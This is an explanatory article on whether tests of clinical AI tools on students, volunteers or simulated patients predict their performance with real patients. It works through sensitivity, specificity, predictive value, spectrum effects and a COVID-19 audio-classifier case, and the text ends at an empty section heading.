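# External validity of clinical AI evaluations: when tests on students or the general public do not predict performance with patients

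## What a clinical AI test measures, and for whom

Clinical AI systems are programs that detect illness, advise on it or treat it. Some classify scans, others predict risk from medical records, and since about 2022 a growing number have been chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT. Someone has to test such a system before a clinic adopts it, but patients are hard to recruit, so researchers often use substitute participants: students, online volunteers, actors, or a second language model instructed to answer as a patient would (a simulated patient). External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for people or settings outside the study. For clinical AI, the question is mostly whether a result from substitute participants also holds for the target population, meaning the patients the makers intend the system for, in the setting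 where they will use it.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the agreement between ChatGPT-4 and validated questionnaires in screening for anxiety*, had ChatGPT-4 adapt two standard self-report questionnaires, the PHQ-9 (nine items on depressive symptoms, scored from 0 to 27 in total) and the GAD-7 (seven items on anxiety). Two hundred college students' scores on the ChatGPT versions agreed fairly well with their scores on the originals, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety (1 means the two sets of scores are identical). Liu and colleagues recommended further studies in different populations.

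A psychiatrist who reads this and considers using the tool in an outpatient clinic adds three assumptions of their own: that outpatients would answer as students do, that a tool that agrees with the PHQ-9 detects depression, and that people ill enough to attend a psychiatric clinic would be able to finish the questions.

### Three roles a participant can play

In some tests, participants only supply the data that a system classifies. In an October 2026 benchmark, *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, language models received undergraduates' questionnaire answers, rewritten as short profiles, and predicted who would screen positive on the Self-Rating Depression Scale. The 2,186 students in the test set did not interact with a model. Student samples probably include few severe cases and few people with other disorders that produce answers similar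 to those of depression, so a model could do well on students and badly on patients even if every student answered honestly. The researchers presented the work as an offline benchmark on existing data, and such data can support little more than that.

Participants can also be the system's users. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that takes people through the PHQ-9 by text or voice. Their 132 adult volunteers in the UK and China gave it 8.4 out of 10 for comfort. But 88.7% of them had a degree, 64.4% regularly used language models, and only 19.7% had ever had conventional mental health support. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on the website Syfrah, people with severe psychiatric diagnoses and anyone in active treatment for depression with a psychiatrist were ineligible. Those criteria would exclude many of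 the patients at an outpatient clinic.

Data cleaning also changed whom the study measured. Of 191 people who enrolled, Guo and colleagues dropped 32 who completed less than 80% of the questionnaire, 12 whose answers were incoherent or AI-generated, and 15 who gave empty replies to the open questions, such as a single word. Some of these people were no doubt just careless, but a depressed patient might well give up halfway or answer in one word. A usability score that leaves them out describes the people for whom the conversation worked. Within the sample, people with and without earlier mental health support rated the helpfulness of the chatbot's recommendations differently, though only 26 people had received such support.

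In some tests, the participants are the people the system treats. *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, from January 2025, studied a Korean social chatbot, Luda Lee, with 176 students whose average age was 22.6. The researchers had recruited 234 participants and excluded 19 because they reported suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. They compared their sample's loneliness with that of Korean university students generally and judged the sample representative of students. That is the right check if the chatbot is for students, but patients may benefit differently. Someone with mild symptoms has less room to improve, and someone with severe symptoms may need more than conversation, so the same program could help one group and do little for the other, even if both enjoyed using it.

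Different people may fill these roles within one paper. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy of a ChatGPT-based depression interview on 115 people who had come to a psychological consultation centre in Zhengzhou, China. They measured satisfaction on 67 other people, all university students. The students preferred the chatbot to the paper-style questionnaire by a small margin (20.26 against 19.50, on a scale that ran to 25). The abstract describes the cohort of 115 and then attributes the higher satisfaction to "participants", so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the depressed attendees liked it too. Nobody measured that. (Students also serve as raters who grade AI output, which is a question about measurement and not about participants.)

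### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Jin and colleagues scored the chatbot against psychiatrists' diagnoses and published the raw counts, so their accuracy data make a good worked example. Their reference standard, the best available method of establishing a person's true condition, was the diagnosis of the licensed psychiatrist on duty. The chatbot asked about the seven symptoms in a short form of the Beck Depression Inventory, turned the free-text answers into a score from 0 to 21, and flagged anyone who scored 3 or more.

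| | Psychiatrist diagnosed depression | Psychiatrist found no depression |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot flagged the person | 25 | 10 |
| Chatbot cleared the person | 3 | 77 |
| Total | 28 | 87 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 25 of 28 (89.3%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system clears, here 77 of 87 (88.5%). Each uses only one column of the table, so neither depends directly on how many people in the sample had depression. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 25 of 35 (71.4%). It uses a row total, which includes people with and without depression, so it changes with prevalence (the share of a population that has the condition).

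Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2, the chatbot would have flagged 96.4% of the depressed attendees but cleared only 73.6% of the others; with a cut-off of 4, the figures would have been 78.6% and 97.7%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Jin and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.953 for the chatbot and 0.859 for the ordinary PHQ-9 in the same people.

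These figures are good but uncertain. With only 28 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from roughly 73% to 96%. Jin and colleagues also chose the threshold of 3 because it worked best in these 115 people, which tends to slightly overstate a test's accuracy. Even new participants of the same kind would probably give somewhat lower figures.

Jin and colleagues tested real attendees with real diagnoses, which is far closer to clinical practice than most studies come, but their study population was still narrower than the centre's clientele. They considered 164 attendees, 49 of whom had depression. They did not invite the 12 with severe depression, because they thought it wrong to try an unproven tool on them. Two more could not operate the keyboard, and seven withdrew or lost the session to technical faults, which left 28 of the 49. The criteria also excluded people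 with any other primary mental disorder. The chatbot was therefore not tested on the sickest people or on those whose illness might be mistaken for depression, and a test's sensitivity and specificity can change when the mix of patients changes (the spectrum effect).

### What external validity is not

Recruiting real patients does not ensure internal validity, the extent to which a study gets the right answer about its own participants. An October 2026 review by Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, includes a 2023 study in which 34 people from primary care and the health workforce used a chatbot called Vickybot. Their burnout fell moderately within two weeks, but because the study had no comparison group, it is unclear whether the chatbot helped them or their burnout would have fallen anyway.

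Construct validity concerns whether the label measures the illness at all. According to Morales Gil and colleagues' table, the ChatGPT version of the PHQ-9 in the college study had an AUC of 0.96. Jin and colleagues' chatbot had an AUC of 0.953. The two figures measure different things. The first is the chance of ranking a student with a high PHQ-9 score above a student with a low one, and the second is the chance of ranking a person with a psychiatrist's diagnosis above a person without one. Reviews tend to blur this distinction. Morales Gil and colleagues report that generative models reached sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.93 for depression and anxiety, but the studies they reviewed used different reference standards. Some compared a model with a questionnaire and others with a clinical diagnosis, and two used written scenarios with no human participants.

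Labelling students by PHQ-9 score instead of by psychiatric interview changes which students count as at risk. In *Validation of the patient health questionnaire-9 and the generalized anxiety disorder-7*, a 2022 study, 1,368 Lithuanian university students filled in the questionnaires online, and trained interviewers later gave a structured psychiatric interview to eligible students who had left a phone number. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more had 71% sensitivity and 66% specificity for students at increased risk of a mood or anxiety disorder. A chatbot that exactly reproduced PHQ-9 scores would have the same sensitivity and specificity, and would wrongly flag about 34 of every 100 students who were not at increased risk according to the interview. Guo and colleagues cite higher pooled estimates, from many populations, of 85% to 94% specificity for depression at the same cut-off.

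In Zhengzhou the error was in the opposite direction. The depressed attendees had a median PHQ-9 score of only 6, and a cut-off of 9 caught a quarter of them. At the conventional cut-off of 10, a tool that agreed perfectly with the PHQ-9 would therefore have missed at least 21 of the 28 people whom the psychiatrists had diagnosed. Excluding severe cases accounts for part of this. Even so, the psychiatrist considering the student-tested tool should probably worry first about the use of PHQ-9 scores as the label, and only then about the tool having been tested on students.

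A model can also fail at a new hospital with similar patients because the scanner is a different make, staff code diagnoses differently, or the intake questions come in a different order. Machine-learning researchers call testing on data from another site "external validation". The term can mislead, because a model may pass at five hospitals with similar patients and remain untested on anyone else. New data from the same source are even weaker evidence of how a model will perform on other populations. The October 2026 benchmark held a further 2,258 records in reserve, which was a sensible precaution against tuning a model to one batch of data, but those records also came from undergraduates.

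If the label and the study are both sound, the remaining question is whether the system would give the same result in the patients it is meant for. This requires at least overlap, which means that every kind of person in the target population also appears in the study, and exchangeability, which means that study participants and patients who are alike on the measured characteristics would give the same results.

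### Why researchers use substitutes, and how often

Researchers test on students or the general public largely because it is faster. Guo and colleagues recruited for the HopeBot study through social media and posters, and collected all their data between 1 March and 3 April 2025. Jin and colleagues took from July 2024 to January 2025 to screen 164 attendees, and finished with fewer participants. They also needed a psychiatrist for every diagnosis, which is the expensive part of any study with a proper reference standard. Consent adds to the work. The ethics committee at University College London treated HopeBot as a high-risk application even though its users were volunteers from the general public, and severely ill people may not be able to give informed consent.

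Risk is the most defensible reason to test a chatbot without patients, since one that mishandles a suicidal patient can do harm that a debriefing cannot undo. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, therefore used simulated patients and had clinical experts take part in the evaluation. The chatbot delivers behavioural activation, a therapy that gets depressed people to plan and carry out meaningful activities. The team worked with psychotherapists to build the simulated patients from case vignettes, varying their severity, age, gender and traits such as willingness to disclose and openness to suggestions. The preprint, *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025), describes such users as a "risk-free alternative or supplement to human participants".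 This seems right as a first stage, because a failure with a simulated patient hurts nobody. The word "alternative" needs care, though, because the first real patients will encounter any problems that the simulated ones did not reveal.

For a long time, few evaluations got beyond that stage. The best-known count is *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, January 2025), which reviewed 519 studies that had appeared by early 2024. Inside Precision Medicine reported that one in twenty used real patient data. Medical knowledge, such as the answers to licensing exams, was among the most common subjects tested. Accuracy was a main measure in 95.4% of the studies, while 4.6% looked at deployment.

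Newer reviews have found a higher share of studies using real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Simulated scenarios were used in 1,857 of them, exam-style tasks in 1,704, and real-world patient data in 1,048 (about 23%). In 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, the models beat humans a third of the time, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was. An October 2025 review of 187 eye-care studies, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found that nearly the same share, 24.1%, used real patient data. Another 25.7% gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell.

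*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the 519-study and 4,609-study counts together as evidence of one continuing problem. The rise from 5% to 23% between them may be partly real, but its size is uncertain because the reviewers searched different periods and drew up their own categories, and Chen and colleagues used a language model to help with the sorting.

A larger problem is that a study can count as using "real patient data" even if no patient has touched the system or received anything from it, as when a model summarises a thousand genuine discharge letters. The 23% therefore mostly reflects patients as sources of data. Prospective studies are a better guide to patients as users or as people under treatment. Among their 4,609 studies, Chen and colleagues found 19 prospective randomised trials that used real-world patient data, about one in 240. There was even less evidence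 for therapy chatbots. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to May 2025 for LLM counselling chatbots and included 20 studies, none of which reported a registered randomised trial or an independent clinical validation in real-world care.

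## How prevalence and the mix of cases change accuracy

When a screening tool flags someone, the clinician needs to know how likely that person is to have the condition. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV). It can fall sharply when the tool is used in a new population, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, though these often change too.

### Bayes' rule and predictive value

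Among everyone tested, the share who have the condition and get flagged is sensitivity × prevalence. The share who do not have it and get flagged anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the predictive value:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Bayes' rule explains how prevalence changes a test's predictive values. Suppose a tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and 1,000 people take it in each of two places.

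| | 5% prevalence | 40% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 50 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 360 |
| People without the condition | 950 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 140 (32%) | 360 of 420 (86%) |

The tool is wrong about one person in ten in both places. At 5% prevalence, though, so many people don't have the condition that a 10% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real cases. Negative results, by contrast, are more reliable at the lower prevalence. Of the people who test negative, 99% are free of the condition at 5% prevalence, compared with 93% at 40%.

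The same calculation applies to the depression chatbot that Jin and colleagues tested in Zhengzhou. Its positive predictive value of 71.4% comes from a sample in which 24% of people had depression. In a general population with 5% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 29%.

Sometimes the prevalence in a study is set by how the researchers chose their sample. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of spinal epidural abscess, a dangerous infection beside the spinal cord. The researchers compared 63 emergency patients who had an abscess with 126 controls who had spine pain but no abscess. Five of the cases and one of the controls had the "classic triad" of fever, spine pain and a neurological deficit, so the researchers reported a predictive value of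 five in six, or 83%. But a third of the sample had an abscess only because the researchers had picked two controls per case. If one in a hundred such patients had an abscess, the same data would give a predictive value of about 9%. Similarly, a predictive value taken directly from an AI benchmark with equal numbers of cases and controls applies only where half of all patients are ill.

Readers can correct for this by putting the local prevalence into the formula. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, as medical courses have often taught. They do if the two populations differ only in prevalence, but the new one usually contains different kinds of people as well.

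### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two recurring faults. Some studies included too narrow a range of sick people, healthy people or both. In others, the people interpreting the test and those making the diagnosis had not worked independently. Their examples were two blood tests, the carcinoembryonic antigen test (for a protein that some cancers release) and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test (which uses a dye to detect bacterial infection). They thought avoiding these faults might have prevented the early enthusiasm for both tests.

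Later writers called the problem of the narrow range "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. A study can measure accuracy correctly in its own participants, and the mistake is to apply that figure to a different group.

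An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A program flags 95% of severe cases of an illness and 60% of mild ones. It clears 97% of healthy people, but only 75% of people with a look-alike condition, meaning another illness that produces similar symptoms. Researchers test it on a sample in which 80% of the cases are severe and all the controls are healthy. They find:

- sensitivity = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88
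- specificity = 0.97

A clinic then adopts the program. Only 30% of its cases are severe, and half of its patients without the illness have a look-alike condition. There the figures are:

- sensitivity = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.705
- specificity = 0.50 × 0.97 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.86

If 20% of the clinic's patients have the illness, the consequences per 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | With the study's figures | In the clinic |
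|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, of 200 | 24 | 59 |
| False alarms, among 800 people without the illness | 24 | 112 |
| Positive predictive value | 88% | 56% |

The two columns differ only in the proportions of each kind of person. The program is the same, and so is its chance of flagging each kind. The clinic could not have foreseen the difference by correcting for prevalence, because the 88% figure already uses the correct prevalence of 20%.

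Nearly all of the fall in predictive value comes from the look-alikes. If the clinic had the study's share of severe cases but its own look-alikes, the predictive value would still fall to 61%. With its own mild cases and no look-alikes, it would be 85%. The mild cases mainly increase the number of people the program misses, which more than doubles. A clinic that tracked only how often the flags were right would hardly notice this increase.

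The example assumes that mild cases are harder to detect. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why this tends to be true. Many illnesses are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for instance, begins at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Every measurement contains some error, and a small error is enough to misclassify someone whose true value is 7.1, but not someone whose true value is 12. A test's accuracy in a population therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. Sensitivity and specificity would be independent of the population only if the disease were all-or-nothing, or the test perfect, and errors were equally likely in people with and without the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues say these conditions rarely hold.

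They also simulated the effect by moving the whole population up or down the scale, so that the disease became more or less common. As it became more common, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, each by as much as 30%. In a second scenario, the population formed two separate groups, one healthy and one clearly ill, with few people in between. When 20% of people were ill in both scenarios, the same kind of test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the first population, and 98% and 99% in the second. A study that takes its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community may well produce two such groups.

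The mix of people in a study can affect whether a test seems worth using. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. At that accuracy, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection in the doctor's patients. Another report tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. A doctor who trusted the first report would prescribe antibiotics to many patients who didn't need them.

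A small group of patients who resemble those with the disease can noticeably lower a test's specificity. Kohn and colleagues reanalysed a study of B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a blood test for acute heart failure, in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 (9%) had a chronically weak left ventricle but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Their average BNP level was 346 pg/mL, compared with 110 pg/mL in the other 770. The test's specificity was 76% with these 72 patients in the sample and would have been about 82% without them. They belonged in the sample because emergency doctors have to distinguish such patients from those with acute heart failure.

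### How accuracy moves with prevalence across thousands of studies

The largest body of evidence comes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. In 2023, researchers analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy from 552 meta-analyses in 92 Cochrane reviews. They sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence, so they compared studies of the same test. They also adjusted for the type of test, the kind of disease, the setting and the risk of bias. They left out case-control studies, which recruit ill and well people separately and so have no natural prevalence.

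Compared with studies in the lowest quarter of prevalence, the odds that a test detected a true case were 17% higher in the second quarter, 32% higher in the third and 47% higher in the top quarter. The odds that it correctly ruled out the disease in someone without it were 26%, 35% and 53% lower in the same quarters. The intervals around these figures are narrow (for the top quarter, 37% to 58% higher for sensitivity and 49% to 56% lower for specificity). With these odds ratios, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% where the disease is rarest would have a sensitivity of roughly 85% and a specificity of roughly 81% where it is most common.

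Prevalence is probably a sign of who is in the sample. It can hardly be the cause itself, since adding more patients of the same kind to either group would leave both figures unchanged. Patients who reach a specialist clinic tend to be sicker than those who see a family doctor, and those who turn out not to have the disease still had some reason to be referred. Errors in the reference standard may also contribute, because their effect on measured accuracy varies with prevalence. The researchers could not separate these explanations with their data, and only 14 of the 92 reviews discussed the spectrum effect as a possible reason for differences in accuracy.

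The finding for specificity is probably the more reliable of the two. An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found significant links between accuracy and prevalence in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. The accuracy of an individual test can change much more than the average. In studies of spiral CT scans for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence increased from 25% to 82%.

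When an AI system that does well in a specialist clinic is used to screen the public, the most likely change is lower sensitivity and higher specificity. It would then miss more of the milder cases and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy people. Because most people screened are healthy, its positive predictive value may still be poor.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

In the Cochrane data, sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions. Case-control studies can raise both. Kohn and colleagues describe the extreme version of this design as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well", which excludes borderline cases from both groups.

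The usual measure of this inflation is the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that an ill person tests positive divided by the odds that a well person does. It combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, and a useless test has a ratio of 1. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses to see which design features went with higher ratios. Studies with severe cases and healthy controls had ratios 4.9 times as high as studies that followed an ordinary clinical cohort. This is the largest effect they found and also the least certain. Only five studies had such a design, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation. The invented program above has a diagnostic odds ratio of about 237 in the study and 15 in the clinic, a 16-fold difference. That is within the interval but well above the average,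 so it would be unwise to expect a fall that large every time.

The five studies came from two meta-analyses. The overestimate was severe in the one on a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller in the one on the CAGE, a short questionnaire about drinking. One questionnaire is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the figure of 4.9 to chatbots that ask about mood.

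Other case-control designs had a relative ratio of 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4), so recruiting cases and controls separately may do little harm if each group is realistic. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 earlier studies. According to Rutjes and colleagues, it also found that unrepresentative patients tended to make tests look better than they were.

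Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively also had higher ratios, by a factor of 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1), perhaps because researchers had skipped the complicated cases. Kohn and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies, which enrolled a total of 146 patients who were conveniently available, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required operators to commit to a result on unclear scans. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues assume that the first two studies left out unclear scans, but could not confirm this. A chatbot study that deletes abandoned or one-word conversations may report higher accuracy for the same reason.

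Selection can also make a test look less accurate. If the reference standard is costly or invasive, doctors may not order it for patients whose diagnosis is obvious, and the study loses its easiest cases. Rutjes and colleagues give this as one reason why earlier research on consecutive enrolment reached different answers.

### COVID-19 detection from recordings

During the pandemic, many research groups trained AI classifiers to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or a voice. By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported encouraging results, 44 of them with scores above 0.90, mostly measured as AUC. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues then tested the idea on a far larger scale as part of the UK government's pandemic response, in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2024).

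Coppock and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in England between March 2021 and March 2022, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR, the reference standard. Each participant read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times and coughed on purpose. When they split participants at random into training and test sets, as earlier researchers had done, their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence.

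The problem came from how participants were recruited. Some came from REACT, a survey that invited a random sample of people on England's National Health Service register, whether or not they felt ill. The others came through the national Test and Trace service, where nearly everyone had taken a test because they had symptoms. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. A model could therefore guess the test result from audible signs of illness.

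Coppock and colleagues showed that accuracy depends on the sample with a simple rule that predicts COVID-19 in anyone who reports a symptom, without using audio.

| Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who enrolled in the study | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Illustrative general population, 2% infected | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

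Among the people who enrolled, a single yes-or-no question did as well as the neural network. The question and the network could have been using different information, so the researchers made a test set in which symptoms could not help. They paired infected and uninfected people exactly on recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom (Coppock and colleagues, 2022 preprint). This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, on whom the classifier's AUC was 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644).

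Further analyses suggested that some of the classifier's remaining accuracy came from unrecorded differences, such as background noise or unreported symptoms, rather than from COVID-19 itself, though Coppock and colleagues do not consider this settled.

Testing on newer data from the same recruitment channels did not reveal the problem. A version of the classifier had an AUC of 0.818 on people who joined after 29 November 2021, and the AUC fell to 0.621 only when the researchers matched these participants too. A developer who had held back the latest recordings as a final check would have concluded that the system worked.

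The matched figure of 0.619 measures how much information the sound adds to what people can report about themselves, which is little. It should not be quoted as the classifier's accuracy in the general public, because infected and uninfected people do not have identical symptoms in any real population. To estimate performance in the public, Coppock and colleagues drew a different test set, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The AUC there was 0.733 for audio, 0.757 for a model that used only reported symptoms and demographic details, and 0.787 for the two together. The AUC for audio fell from 0.746 when 10% of uninfected people had symptoms to 0.716 when 30% did, which is another example of the spectrum effect, since uninfected people with ordinary colds are harder to tell apart from infected people.

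A free symptom questionnaire also outperformed the audio classifier on data that another team had collected. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han and colleagues had earlier introduced biases into their own sample on purpose and found that accuracy rose unrealistically. Their sample was also unbalanced, since 84% of infected participants had symptoms, compared with 49% of uninfected participants. On this dataset, Coppock and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.68 for their audio classifier and 0.81 for reported symptoms.

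### Newer comparisons in diagnostic AI

Selected samples remain common in AI research. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a recent review, warns that vendors' datasets may contain more obvious disease and better images than routine screening produces. The effect of this selection varies, and some newer comparisons have found surprisingly little difference.

The most direct comparison is *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis that pooled 11 selected and 11 unselected groups of patients. Sensitivity was 0.89 in the selected groups and 0.85 in the unselected groups, and specificity was 0.93 and 0.92, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap widely. Even if the differences are real, the positive predictive value at 20% prevalence would fall only from 76% to 73%. However, the programs and hospitals differed,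 so the effect of patient selection could have been hidden if weaker programs were tested on easier patients and stronger programs on harder ones. Testing the same program on both kinds of sample would be far more informative.

A second meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, covers programs that look for dying bone in the hip. Pooled specificity was 0.93 in eight studies with healthy controls and 0.96 in four studies whose controls had other diseases, although in theory controls with similar-looking diseases should lower specificity. This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of controls, because sensitivity was also higher in the second group, at 0.95 against 0.89. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so a change of controls cannot explain that difference. The studies must have differed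 in other ways, perhaps in the quality of the programs or the stage of the disease.

There are also good reasons to use carefully built case-control samples. Few women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a study that enrols everyone needs a very large number of images. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that a case-control dataset gave results statistically similar to those from full cohorts, provided that the researchers collected the data strictly and then reweighted it to a realistic ratio of cancers to healthy women. Strict collection presumably mattered because reweighting corrects the prevalence but cannot add small tumours or confusing benign lumps that the original collection left out.

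### Which way the error goes with students

Most of this evidence concerns samples that were too easy, and it does not show that a chatbot tested on students will always do worse with patients. The samples that inflate both sensitivity and specificity pair healthy controls with severe cases, whereas student samples probably have few severe cases and few people whose condition resembles the one being tested for.

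To see the effect on the invented program from earlier, suppose one in ten of the ill students is a severe case and all the other students are healthy. The student study then finds a sensitivity of 0.635 and a specificity of 0.97, while the clinic's true figures are 0.705 and 0.86. The study therefore understates how many ill patients the program will catch and overstates how well it will clear the rest. A single summary number can hide both errors. The average of sensitivity and specificity, for example, is 80% among the students and 78% in the clinic, but the students' figures would predict a positive predictive value of 84% in a clinic with 20% prevalence, where the true value is 56%. Rutjes and colleagues warn that the diagnostic odds ratio can also miss such opposing changes in sensitivity and specificity.

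The Zhengzhou study tested real attendees but excluded people with severe depression and people with other primary mental disorders. If Jin and colleagues had included the 12 people with severe depression and the chatbot had flagged them all, its sensitivity would have been 92.5% (37 of 40) instead of 89.3%. Leaving them out therefore probably made the chatbot look slightly worse than it was. Excluding people with other primary mental disorders probably made it look better, but the size of that error is unknown because those people never took the test.

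How far results from students misstate a depression chatbot's accuracy with patients depends on which students are tested and where the chatbot will be used. During exams, many students who are not depressed sleep badly and cannot concentrate, so a sample recruited then might contain nearly as many people who only appear depressed as a clinic sample would. If the chatbot is meant for a university counselling service, the mild cases in a student sample may be typical of the patients there. If researchers compare only the students with the highest and lowest questionnaire scores, they leave out those in between, and sensitivity and specificity will both be too high. Enrolling consecutive patients at the intended clinic would remove most of the guesswork. Otherwise, someone has to work out who the cases and non-cases were and how each group differs from the clinic's patients.

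A flawed study can still be informative if the likely direction of its error is clear. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a test that has low specificity even though its controls were healthy medical student volunteers. The test would wrongly flag patients whose illnesses resemble the target disease more often than healthy students, so it will have a serious problem with false positives in practice. High specificity in the same students would be very weak evidence of high specificity in patients.

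## Distressed students and diagnosed patients

Psychologists studied students in place of depressed patients long before depression chatbots existed. They typically gave a symptom questionnaire to a large class and counted the high scorers as depressed. Such a group is called an analogue sample, meaning people without a diagnosis who stand in for diagnosed patients because they score high on a symptom questionnaire. AI researchers rarely use the term, but they create an analogue sample whenever they count every student above a questionnaire cut-off as a case and report how many of those cases their system found.

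Results from high-scoring students are informative about patients only if a high score means roughly what a diagnosis means and the signs that identify these students also identify patients. Psychologists argued throughout the 1990s over what high scores mean. The evidence about the signs is more recent and comes mostly from small studies.

### A high PHQ-9 score and a diagnosis

People answering the PHQ-9 rate how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks: loss of interest, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feelings of failure, poor concentration, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Many AI datasets use the PHQ-8, which leaves out the question on self-harm and keeps the usual cut-off of 10.

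These nine items correspond to the nine symptoms of major depression in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. To be diagnosed, a person must have at least five of the symptoms nearly every day for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause real distress or interfere with daily life. The interviewer must also rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a physical illness or a history of mania. A student who answers "several days" to eight questions and "more than half the days" to the other scores 10 without having any symptom nearly every day. This student screens positive, but an interviewer probably would not diagnose major depression.

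People diagnosed with depression can also have low scores, as in Zhengzhou. Someone who reports having five symptoms nearly every day scores at least 15, but the depressed attendees there had a median score of 6. Either the psychiatrists diagnosed milder forms of depression, or they and the attendees judged the same symptoms differently. *Beyond Detection* (Adler, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews some reasons for such disagreements. Some people report brief or recent symptoms as if they had lasted the full two weeks. Others are not fully aware of their symptoms, so their scores change as their awareness does. Two people whose behaviour has changed in the same way can therefore give different answers.

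The Lithuanian validation study indicates roughly how often students' PHQ-9 scores disagree with interviews. It found a specificity of 66%. If one student in ten were at increased risk of a mood or anxiety disorder, the PHQ-9's accuracy in that study would mean that only 19% of high scorers were at increased risk. If the specificity were 90%, which is closer to the pooled estimates from other populations, the share would be 44%. So it is quite possible that most of the "depressed" students in an analogue sample have no disorder.

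### The continuity debate

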